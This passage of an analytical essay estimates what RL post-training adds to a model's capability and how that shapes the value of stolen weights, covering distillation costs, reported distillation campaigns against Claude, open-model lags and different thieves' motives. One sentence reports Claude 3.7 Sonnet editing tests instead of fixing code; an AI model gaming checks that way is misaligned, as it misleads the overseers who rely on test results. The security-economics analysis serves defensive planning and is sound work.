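Yue and colleagues tested fairly short RL runs, so their results may show the limits of those runs rather than of RL in general. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that this enabled the model to solve letter-grid puzzles that were beyond its base model, which was poor at that type of puzzle. The paper also reports that RL in stages brought a model to a 100% pass rate on a family of synthetic problems designed to require new strategies.

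ProRL's gains stopped after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted them by increasing attempts per task from 16 to 512. The pass@k formula shows why this can help. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 includes a success 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 includes one 40% of the time. Larger groups can therefore help the model learn harder tasks. A group of 512 requires 32 times as many rollouts per task as a group of 16, although the larger batches nearly doubled the number of rollouts the chips could produce in a given time.

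The largest public experiment suggests that both effects occur in one run. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran RL directly on a base model with a trillion weights. They describe an early discovery phase, which widens the range of problems the model can solve, and then a longer sharpening phase, in which the model improves within that range. If frontier runs follow the same pattern, much of the compute in a long run goes into reliability.

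### Experiments that control what the base model knows

Nobody can be sure that an ordinary base model lacked a skill before RL. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace short strings with single letters, for example "dff" with "b". The model had to reduce a long string to one letter in at most 256 tokens.

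On the two hardest levels, the step-by-step solution exceeded the length limit, and the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several replacements into one step. Its pretraining data contained no such steps. A version of the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, gave a similar result on logic circuits. At four difficulty levels, the model trained with RL solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024.

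This is good evidence that RL can build procedures the base model didn't have. But these problems were hard because of the token limit, which someone running a base model could raise. Some of the new ability may therefore be the ability to do the same work in fewer tokens.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found more modest effects. The researchers taught one model to reason forwards from known facts, another to reason backwards from the goal, and a third to do both. On harder problems, RL stopped improving the single-strategy models' results at 50–60%. The third model did better because it could learn through RL which strategy suited which problem.

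Results for agents are less certain. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-weight model before and after RL on 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on what the first found. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 and the RL model 81. The RL model solved five that the original didn't, and failed one that the original solved. They conclude that RL expands what agents can do, but the difference is small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. On maths problems, which weren't part of the RL, each model solved three that the other didn't.

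#### The chess experiment

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to vary pretraining and RL together. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games and fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play. They then ran RL on puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move was correct. The study covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

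More RL raised pass@1 throughout. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made correct moves that the model already preferred more likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves that the model already favoured more likely. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

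### How much RL depends on the base

The chess models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predicted human moves, was an excellent predictor of their scores after RL. The rank correlation ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value across different amounts of RL, and was strongest with the most. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in maths with a 1-billion-weight language model, using 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

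They used these results to fit a rule for dividing a budget between pretraining and RL. The best RL share rose from about 20% of FLOP for a 50-million-weight model to 28% for a 680-million-weight one. They assumed a FLOP costs the same in either stage, but if returns are roughly logarithmic, as in the formula in the previous section, the same percentages apply to spending even when RL's FLOP are more expensive. That puts the chess result around the lower end of the earlier 25–40% estimate for frontier models.

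In larger language models, the results of RL depend on the base in a similar way. Tan and colleagues applied the same RL recipe to two models of nearly the same size. The 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 then scored about 59% on held-back maths problems, while a Llama 3 model scored about 50%. Larger models also learned faster, though the advantage grew more slowly above 32 billion weights. After a first stage of RL, Tang and colleagues' trillion-weight model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, while a related model with 104 billion weights scored 65.3%. Part of that difference probably existed before RL.

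In the artificial-language experiment, the order of the pretraining data mattered. The model discovered the combined steps during RL only if it had seen several replacements in a row during pretraining. A model that had seen about as many replacements, but more scattered, did much worse. A thief who wants to run their own RL therefore benefits from a better base model, which performs better before RL and usually improves faster during it.

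### How much of the file changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after RL or preference training, covering seven training methods. Only 5–30% of the weights had changed noticeably. The changes were spread across nearly all of the model's weight matrices (the tables of numbers that make up its layers). Runs with different data or methods changed far more of the same weights than chance would explain.

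Changing a small fraction of the weights can double or triple a model's score, so these findings don't show that RL adds little. Someone with the base model can't work out the new weight values without training it. Even if they knew which weights to change, they would still need tasks and graders to find the right values.

The finding does affect how much data a thief has to move. If the base model is already public, the thief needs only the differences. If RL changed 5–30% of the 379 billion weights in the largest K2-Horizon model, the new values would take up 38–227 gigabytes. Marking which weights had changed, at one bit for every weight in the model, would add 47 gigabytes, for a total of 85–275 gigabytes instead of 758 for the full model. The saving would be smaller if extensive mid-training or fine-tuning had also changed more of the weights.

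### Turning a gain into compute

Unlike pass@k, compute-equivalent gain helps estimate the monetary value of an improvement, because it measures how much more pretraining a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. Epoch AI calculated it for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of earlier GPT models, found the point on the curve that matched o1's score, and divided the compute at that point by GPT-4o's. By this estimate, matching o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, would have taken about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute without reasoning training.

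A simplified version of the curve shows how sensitive this number is. Let L be the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), and let s be the amount by which L rises with each tenfold increase in pretraining:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^((L_after − L_before) ÷ s)

Suppose reasoning training lifts a score from 50% to 72%, so that L rises from 0 to 0.94.

| Rise in L per tenfold increase in pretraining (s) | Compute-equivalent gain |
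|---|---|
| 2 | 3 times |
| 1 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 77 times |

The same 22-point improvement looks much larger on a test where scores rise slowly with pretraining than on one where they rise quickly. Reasoning training also helps more on some tests than others, and it helps most in maths and programming, where programs can check answers during RL. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and little on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition maths as on GPQA Diamond.

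The figure of 9 also includes the benefit of longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could roughly separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, but the model wrote 10–20 times as many tokens with extended thinking.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it compares models from 2024, when reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. RL runs have since become much larger. Developers also now include worked examples of reasoning in mid-training, so a 2026 base model already has some of the capability that o1 gained. Multiplying the cost of a current base model by nine is therefore not a sound way to estimate the value of its post-training.

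Even for o1, that calculation would have overstated what a thief saved. Matching o1 with pretraining alone would have taken eight times GPT-4o's pretraining compute on top of the original run, whereas reasoning training took less than 0.2 times. A thief saves only what the less expensive route would have cost, and for anyone who knew the method, that was reasoning training, which needed at most one-fortieth as much added compute. Compute-equivalent gain measures how much extra pretraining compute would match an improvement, which can be far more than the compute needed to reproduce it.

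### What someone with only the base model can do

If RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, the base model is already valuable for tasks whose results can be checked cheaply and reliably. An attacker looking for a software flaw, for example, can run the base model hundreds of times and test each result automatically. With heavier use, repeated attempts soon become expensive. Xiaomi paid about $1.50 to generate each of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rollouts. At that price, needing 15 attempts instead of one would add about $21 per task, so a $2.6 million RL run that made the extra attempts unnecessary would pay for itself after about 120,000 tasks.

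Without a reliable way to check the model's answers, the holder has to do some post-training even if the base model already has every ability. This might take much less work than the developer's original RL, because the model only needs to learn which of its own approaches to prefer.

If RL creates abilities, repeated attempts with the base model won't recover them at any practical cost. The holder would have to rebuild the tasks and graders and repeat enough of the RL to produce those abilities, or copy them from another model's outputs. The post-training premium would then be much closer to what the developer spent.

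The first view fits short maths and programming problems better, at least after RL runs of a few hundred steps. For long agent tasks, there is too little evidence to choose between the two views. MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 14 points on long software projects, but that doesn't show whether the earlier checkpoint would have finished the same projects if given a hundred attempts. For jobs with many steps and no check along the way, it may not matter much which view is right, since a base model that succeeds once in several hundred attempts has little practical use.

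## Pricing the alternatives to stealing a finished model

Someone without a developer's finished weights can download an open model, repeat the post-training, train on a stronger model's outputs, or steal the tasks and graders used to train the original. Stealing the finished model saves at most the cost of the cheapest of these routes that reaches the same standard.

### Open models and how far they trail

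In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. Epoch AI put the average gap from January to May at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October and about seven months on a visual furniture-assembly test in September.

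Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on long tasks and unpublished tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On narrow cyber tasks, it did about as well as a Claude model four months older, but on longer exercises it only matched one seven months older. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found it well behind the strongest closed American models in cyber work. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones.

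One reason for this difference, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, is that a developer can raise its score on a public test by building RL environments that resemble it. On their own selection of agent tests, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. A newer open model, Kimi K3, scored above Claude Fable 5, yet the researchers still preferred Fable for daily work. For a model whose value lies in long agent tasks, a lag of six to ten months is a safer assumption than four.

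These lags are measured from a closed model's public release, but a thief could copy the weights as soon as training ends. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Stealing the weights when training ended would therefore add nearly four months to the thief's lead.

The only drawback of waiting for an open model is the delay. If the ability were worth $20 million a month to someone and the open model were ten months behind, stealing the weights would be worth at most $200 million, and less with every month that passed before the theft.

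A stolen base model is worth nothing if a free one is just as good, and free bases are already good enough for commercial products such as Cursor's Composer. If the stolen base is better, it is worth at most the cost of closing the gap, and that cost can fall quickly. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148.2, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a figure Epoch marks as speculative, and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $105 million for GPT-5 and $9 million for Kimi K2.5.

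Most leading open models are also post-trained, so they reduce the value of stolen post-training too, though more for some skills than others. On Xiaomi's own tests, its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 71.9 on long software projects, between Claude Fable 5's 70.0 and Claude Opus 5's 74.0. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit software flaws, it scored 47.9 against 78.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stealing a closed model would therefore save little for someone who wanted help with long software projects, but potentially a lot for someone who wanted to exploit software flaws.

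### Repeating the post-training

A newcomer with a free base model can buy tasks from the same vendors as the leading developers, though not always the same tasks. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told Huang and Wang that the company designs some datasets with one customer and supplies them to no one else, while several customers can buy others. One training team told Huang and Wang that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model fairly strong in a narrow field. At the Chinese prices for records of user behaviour, 10,000 examples would cost $1.5–4.4 million.

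Xiaomi published about 7,000 free tasks with its RL software. At the usual $200–2,000 each, they would cost $1.4–14 million. An audit found leaked information in two-thirds of these environments, so a newcomer would probably have to repair many of them before using them.

Patel and AJ say RL also needs a larger engineering team than pretraining, because engineers have to build the environments, keep them running and stop the model from cheating. As an example of cheating, they cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

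Mistakes can cost more than the final run. Xiaomi found in early experiments that its usual optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, became less efficient with the large batches it wanted for RL, so it changed the optimiser during mid-training. A newcomer who discovered this only during RL might have to repeat the mid-training. Xiaomi's test without a frozen router, which cost roughly $1.7 million, was also hard to diagnose from benchmark scores, because they stayed the same when the team restored the router's original settings. *MiMo-V2.6* describes both lessons, so the next developer can learn them for free.

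If followers could learn everything this way, they would spend little on experiments. Denain and Wu looked for that pattern and found weak evidence of it. Of the three developers they studied, only MiniMax put a clearly larger share of its research compute into final runs, and that share falls from 22.6% to 12.2% when its video models are excluded. Even at 22.6%, a developer spends $3.40 on other research compute for every dollar spent on final runs.

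The table applies that ratio to a run of Xiaomi's size and to the $560 million RL run estimated earlier for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The team sizes are guesses.

| Item | Small repeat | Large repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Final RL run | $2.6m | $560m |
| Experiments and failed runs | $9m | $1,900m |
| Tasks and environments | $15m | $300m |
| Engineers for one year | $7.5m (50 at $150,000) | $70m (200 at $350,000) |
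| **Total** | **$34m** | **$2,830m** |

The experiments row is probably too high for someone who wants only one model, because the ratio includes research on pretraining and on models the companies never released. The small total is too low to reproduce MiMo-V2.6-Pro from its pretrained base, because most of that model's improvement came from training before RL.

### What a teacher's tokens add

Distillation avoids much of this expense because the student model learns from a teacher that already has the skill. In the simplest version, the teacher writes complete solutions and the student learns to predict them token by token. A teacher token to which the student assigns a 1% probability carries 6.6 bits of information (log2 of 100), compared with at most one bit for a whole attempt scored pass or fail.

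A student that only reads the teacher's solutions never sees what to do after its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score every token in it:

signal for a token = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treats it as arithmetic and fails to account for the ice melting. The next table uses invented probabilities for such an answer and treats each phrase as one token. The RL column assumes that half the attempts in the group succeeded.

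| Part of the student's wrong answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal from the teacher | Signal from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Decides to add up the cubes | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.1 | −0.5 |
| Does the addition | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gives the wrong total | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

RL penalizes every part of the failed answer equally. With the teacher's probabilities, the penalty falls mainly on the decision that caused the failure, and the wrong total gets almost none because it follows from what came before.

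Anyone with a teacher's weights can compute these probabilities, but a customer who receives only text from a closed model has to use the simpler method.

### What distillation has cost

Alibaba's Qwen team compared RL with on-policy distillation on a model with 8 billion weights, in results that Thinking Machines quotes. The model began at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. RL raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800. At $2 per chip-hour, RL would cost about $36,000 and distillation about $3,600. Neither figure includes the cost of training the teacher model.

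Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment, raising a student model from 60% to 70% on the same competition. It calculated that this cost 9 times less than training on a ready-made set of teacher solutions, or about 30 times less if the developer also had to generate the solutions. The comparison relies on extrapolation because nobody ran the more expensive method all the way to 70%.

The largest saving came from a different test, in which Thinking Machines trained a base model with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the same base. The copy matched the RL-trained model in fewer than 10 steps. Because distillation also used smaller batches and shorter attempts, it needed 50–100 times less compute overall. The company's explanation is that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which distillation only has to copy. In another run, training on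 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem brought the student roughly level with its teacher, so distillation can also reduce spending on training tasks.

Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model is a better example for agent work. Xiaomi fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on 77.4 billion tokens of data from MiMo, training it to predict 27.2 billion of them, and then ran separate RL for each field.

| Test | Before | After distillation | After further RL | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
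|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 53.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 89.9 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (using many applications) | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 76.9 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 62.0 |

The fine-tuning took 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP by the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. That costs about $6,600 at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Generating the transcripts would cost far more, up to about $920,000 at the $12 per million tokens that Xiaomi spent on rollouts, though Xiaomi may have spent less by reusing transcripts it already had. Even the higher total is small compared with the cost of repeating the post-training, but the student remained far weaker than MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

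### The reported copying of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. Their main targets were coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader for RL, which would have saved it part of the cost of building its own.

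In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had collected nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had named seven developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*).

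Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The table uses the same average for the other campaigns and prices every token at $15 per million, the rate Mechanize used for model output.

| Developer and date of the report | Exchanges | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1 billion | $17,000 |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 26 billion | $0.4m |
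| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 100 billion | $1.5m |
| Alibaba, June | 29 million | 220 billion | $3.3m |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.2 trillion | $17m |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap. Also, some of the tokens were prompts, for which developers usually charge less, so these prices may be too high.

In a September advisory, the U.S. National Security Agency and other agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese models.

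Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on this copying, and cites this as a reason for export controls on chips. Just Security also concludes that engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent efficiency. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian is right that distillation is common throughout the industry, but that doesn't address the number of exchanges.

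Researchers outside the accused companies mostly give distillation a smaller role than Anthropic does. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge calls it a very good starting point for reasoning but not the main driver of Chinese progress, and expects that ending it would do Chinese developers little harm. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies that lack a large business to supply data. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, though Epoch AI quotes him as saying that broad reasoning ability still requires large-scale RL.

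Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed to approach the frontier several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Its evidence is thin. For instance, Olmo 3 used about a sixth as many tokens as comparable open models, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Still, a several-fold saving fits the experiments above better than either extreme, since distillation greatly improved Xiaomi's small model but left a large gap.

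The dispute also affects the cost of repeating MiMo-V2.6-Pro, because Anthropic's list of seven includes Xiaomi. If Claude outputs contributed to the model's mid-training, its published RL cost leaves out a source of skill that a newcomer without such outputs would have to pay for some other way.

### Where distillation falls short

A distilled model needs enough weights to retain its teacher's abilities. When DeepSeek distilled R1, a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. It also warns that distilled models can do well on the tests their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, especially on recalling facts.

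Copying finished transcripts is also a weak way to learn long tasks, because the student can make an early mistake the teacher never made and then drift further from anything it saw in training. On-policy distillation reduces this problem, but *On Policy Distillation* (jianyuh, 2026) summarises a study that found the method's token-by-token signal brittle on long tasks too and proposed a correction.

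Closed developers can raise the price of training on their models' outputs by hiding the reasoning. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the developer bills for both at $15 per million tokens. The customer pays about 31 cents. If the developer shows only the answer, the customer gets 500 tokens to train on instead of 20,500, so each usable token costs 41 times as much.

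The student also has to work out for itself how to reach the answer. If it succeeds on one attempt in ten, it must generate about 200,000 tokens to produce one correct 20,000-token solution, which brings back the search that distillation was meant to avoid. Hiding the reasoning protects agent work less well, because customers can still see the model's commands and edits.

Hiding a closed model's reasoning is less valuable when developers can distil open models instead. Open models show their reasoning in full, and Lambert's *How distillation is used today* argues that the best of them reduce the need for outputs from Claude or GPT. They also offer a lawful way to distil. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Hidden reasoning therefore mainly raises the cost of acquiring skills that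 closed models have and open ones don't yet. If a developer keeps its best model entirely to itself, outsiders can't distil it.

### Stealing the inputs instead

A rival could also steal the tasks, rubrics and graders that go into post-training. Four terabytes of data leaked from Mercor in 2026, according to Huang and Wang. Mercor then faced a class action, and Meta paused work with the company. Huang and Wang list the leak among the industry's privacy problems, which is consistent with a loss of personal records.

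The size of the leak doesn't reveal how much of it was training material. Four terabytes could hold millions of written tasks with their rubrics, or a few thousand environments at a gigabyte each, or mostly recordings and contractors' documents. What a rival could save depends on which of these it was:

- If the files included 25,000 usable tasks, buying similar ones would cost $5–50 million. The higher price of exclusive rights wouldn't count, because a rival needs equivalent tasks rather than the same ones.
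- A list of experts and their pay could help a rival hire them directly. Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue, so that could save at most about a third of the price of new work, less the cost of managing it.
- Customers' specifications could reveal which skills each developer was training next. They might save a rival some experiments, but there is no good basis for pricing them.

A thief who stole the tasks would have to rebuild the environments for some of them and would still have to pay for the training. At Xiaomi's $56 per task, one pass through 25,000 tasks would cost $1.4 million, not counting the cost of engineers or failed runs.

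## Comparing the value of stolen post-trained weights with that of a stolen base model

A thief who steals a base model avoids the cost of pretraining one, or of obtaining an equally good base elsewhere if that is cheaper. Stealing the finished model adds the post-training premium to that saving:

saving from a stolen base = min(P, S_base)

post-training premium = min(D + R, S_post)

P is the cost of pretraining, D the cost of post-training data and environments, and R the cost of RL compute. S_base is the price of the cheapest equally good base model, and S_post is the price of the cheapest other way to add the same ability. The function min gives the smaller of its two arguments.

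*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of models inside mobile apps, used similar reasoning. It counted a thief's saving as either the licence fee or the development cost, which it put at about $772,000. About $725,000 of that was a year's pay for five engineers. Compute is a much larger part of the cost of a frontier model.

### Three levels of RL spending

Suppose P is 100 and D is 10, in millions of dollars. The table sets R to 4, 100 and 567. An R of 4 is close to the ratio of RL to pretraining that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, and an R of 100 equals the cost of pretraining. At 567, RL makes up 85% of RL and pretraining combined. Cursor gives that percentage for Composer 2.5, but its figure includes other additional training, so 567 is an extreme case.

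| | R = 4 | R = 100 | R = 567 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from a stolen base | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Premium with no substitute | 14 | 110 | 577 |
| Premium if distillation gives equal ability for 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Finished weights, no substitute | 114 | 210 | 677 |
| Finished weights, with distillation | 114 | 115 | 115 |

When distillation is available, spending about 140 times as much on RL raises the premium by only $1 million. Higher spending makes the finished weights much more valuable to steal only if nobody can copy the result cheaply.

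The base model can also have a substitute. Composer 2.5 started from a free model, so a thief would save nothing on its base, and the whole value of the stolen weights would be the premium for post-training. The combined savings on the base and post-training can never exceed the price of the cheapest complete model of equal quality.

### When the copy is worse

Distilled copies usually fall short of the original. The thief can accept the shortfall or close it with more RL, which can be expensive because the last part of an RL run adds the least ability. On the curve Khatri and colleagues fitted, a run that ends at 93% of the possible gain reaches 79% with half the compute. Since 79 is about 85% of 93, a copy with 85% of the finished model's gain is comparable to a model halfway through its RL.

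Suppose such a copy costs 15 and improves under further RL as a half-trained model would. Matching the original then takes the full set of tasks and half the RL compute. The table also includes the case of a thief who accepts the weaker copy and values the missing ability at 30.

| | R = 4 | R = 100 | R = 567 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all the post-training | 14 | 110 | 577 |
| Distil, then do half the RL | 27 | 75 | 309 |
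| Distil and accept the shortfall | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| **Premium if the thief needs full quality** | **14** | **75** | **309** |
| **Premium if the weaker copy will do** | **14** | **45** | **45** |

For a thief who needs full quality, a copy with 85% of the gain cuts the premium by only a third to a half. This estimate assumes that a distilled model learns like a half-trained one, which is untested. If the distilled model learned faster, the premium would be smaller.

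How much the missing ability is worth depends on the task. In the earlier 20-step example, the model completed 82% of jobs after RL. A copy with 85% of RL's gain on each step would get about 96% of steps right instead of 99%, and would complete only 46% of jobs. On short questions, the copy would seem almost as good as the original.

### Adding time and running costs

Theft also saves time, because a thief doesn't have to wait for the model's release. If the release is four months away and each month of early access is worth $20 million, the thief gains another $80 million. At R = 100 with a perfect copy available, that raises the premium from $15 million to $95 million, so early access is worth much more than the saving on distillation.

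Someone who steals only the base model would still need time to post-train it. Xiaomi completed about five RL steps a day. At that pace, the 140 steps that would cost as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro's pretraining would take four weeks, and the thief would first have to assemble the tasks and graders.

Running the stolen model also costs money. RAND estimated in 2024 that this cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It said the thief would otherwise need only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which training stops growing but models think for 100 times longer when answering. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of an old and increasingly cheap training run, and the thief would still have to pay to run the model, which would be most of the total cost.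 Ord concludes that securing weights would matter less.

That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to growth in RL, which moves spending into training and so into the weights. The cost of running a model also doesn't affect the comparison if the alternative is equally large and uses as many reasoning tokens, because the thief would pay it either way. It does matter if the alternative is cheaper to run. If a thief would spend $100 million a year running the stolen model and a smaller distilled model would do the same work for half as much, the stolen model's advantage shrinks by $50 million in the first year.

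### How quickly the value falls

The price of matching a stolen model falls over time. Ord uses an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms and chips make training a model of a given standard about four times cheaper each year. The price of using a model of a given standard falls faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests and found that it fell 13-fold per year.

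The table shows how much of the original value remains at each rate.

| Time since the theft | Cost of training falls 4 times a year | Price of use falls 13 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 53% |
| 6 months | 50% | 28% |
| 12 months | 25% | 8% |
| 24 months | 6% | 0.6% |

The first rate applies to a thief who would otherwise train a model, and the second to one who would otherwise pay for access. Neither rate is constant. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance fell 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later, perhaps because developers can briefly charge extra for something nobody else sells. Rates also differ between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one. The abilities RL adds on long agent tasks may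 hold their value longer than these averages suggest, because open models trail further behind on them.

The cost of repeating RL may fall faster than the cost of repeating pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity can therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Generating rollouts is similar work to running agents, so part of R should fall faster than P. The premium would then lose value faster than the base, even if nobody distilled the model.

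### A rival laboratory with compute

A well-funded laboratory can pretrain its own base model, already has many RL tasks, and can train on rivals' outputs. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the September warning from American agencies named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models that Chinese companies had distilled. If a model has been released, its stolen post-trained weights are probably worth more to such a laboratory than its stolen base model by roughly the cost of distillation plus the value of the time saved.

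Stolen post-trained weights are still more useful for distillation than a customer account, because they give a rival access to the hidden reasoning and allow on-policy distillation. The rival can transfer the skills to its own model without ever releasing the stolen one.

This rival may want the training methods even more than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), argues that stolen weights give immediate ability, while a stolen training method can improve every later model. The method is useful only to a thief with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, and this rival is more likely than most thieves to have them.

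### A state short of chips

A state that can't buy enough chips is short of chip time, and RL uses a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Cursor describes Colossus 2 as having a million H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at about 70,000.

In the earlier example of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, half of it for RL, pretraining needs about 40 million chip-hours and RL needs 280 million at 5% utilisation. At Horinger, pretraining would take 24 days and RL 167. Stealing the base model would save the pretraining time, and stealing the finished model would save the RL time as well. If RL and pretraining used equal chip-hours, which is more plausible, each would take 24 days. On Colossus 2, even the RL run of 280 million chip-hours would take only 12 days.

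Growth in RL therefore makes finished weights more valuable to this state than to a laboratory that spends as much money but has plenty of chips. Where distillation works, it still limits the premium because it needs far less compute, but the state can't distill a model that the developer keeps to itself.

A state with too few chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run a stolen one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million copies of a frontier model as agents at the same time. A state with 1% of that memory could run 330,000 to 1.7 million copies.

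### A criminal group that can't train models

Retraining isn't an option for this group, so the developer's costs are a poor guide to what the theft is worth to it. Its realistic alternative is a free model, and Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The value of a stolen model is therefore the extra income it brings until a free one catches up. If that were $1 million a month for ten months, the theft would be worth $10 million, whether the developer had spent $14 million or $577 million on post-training.

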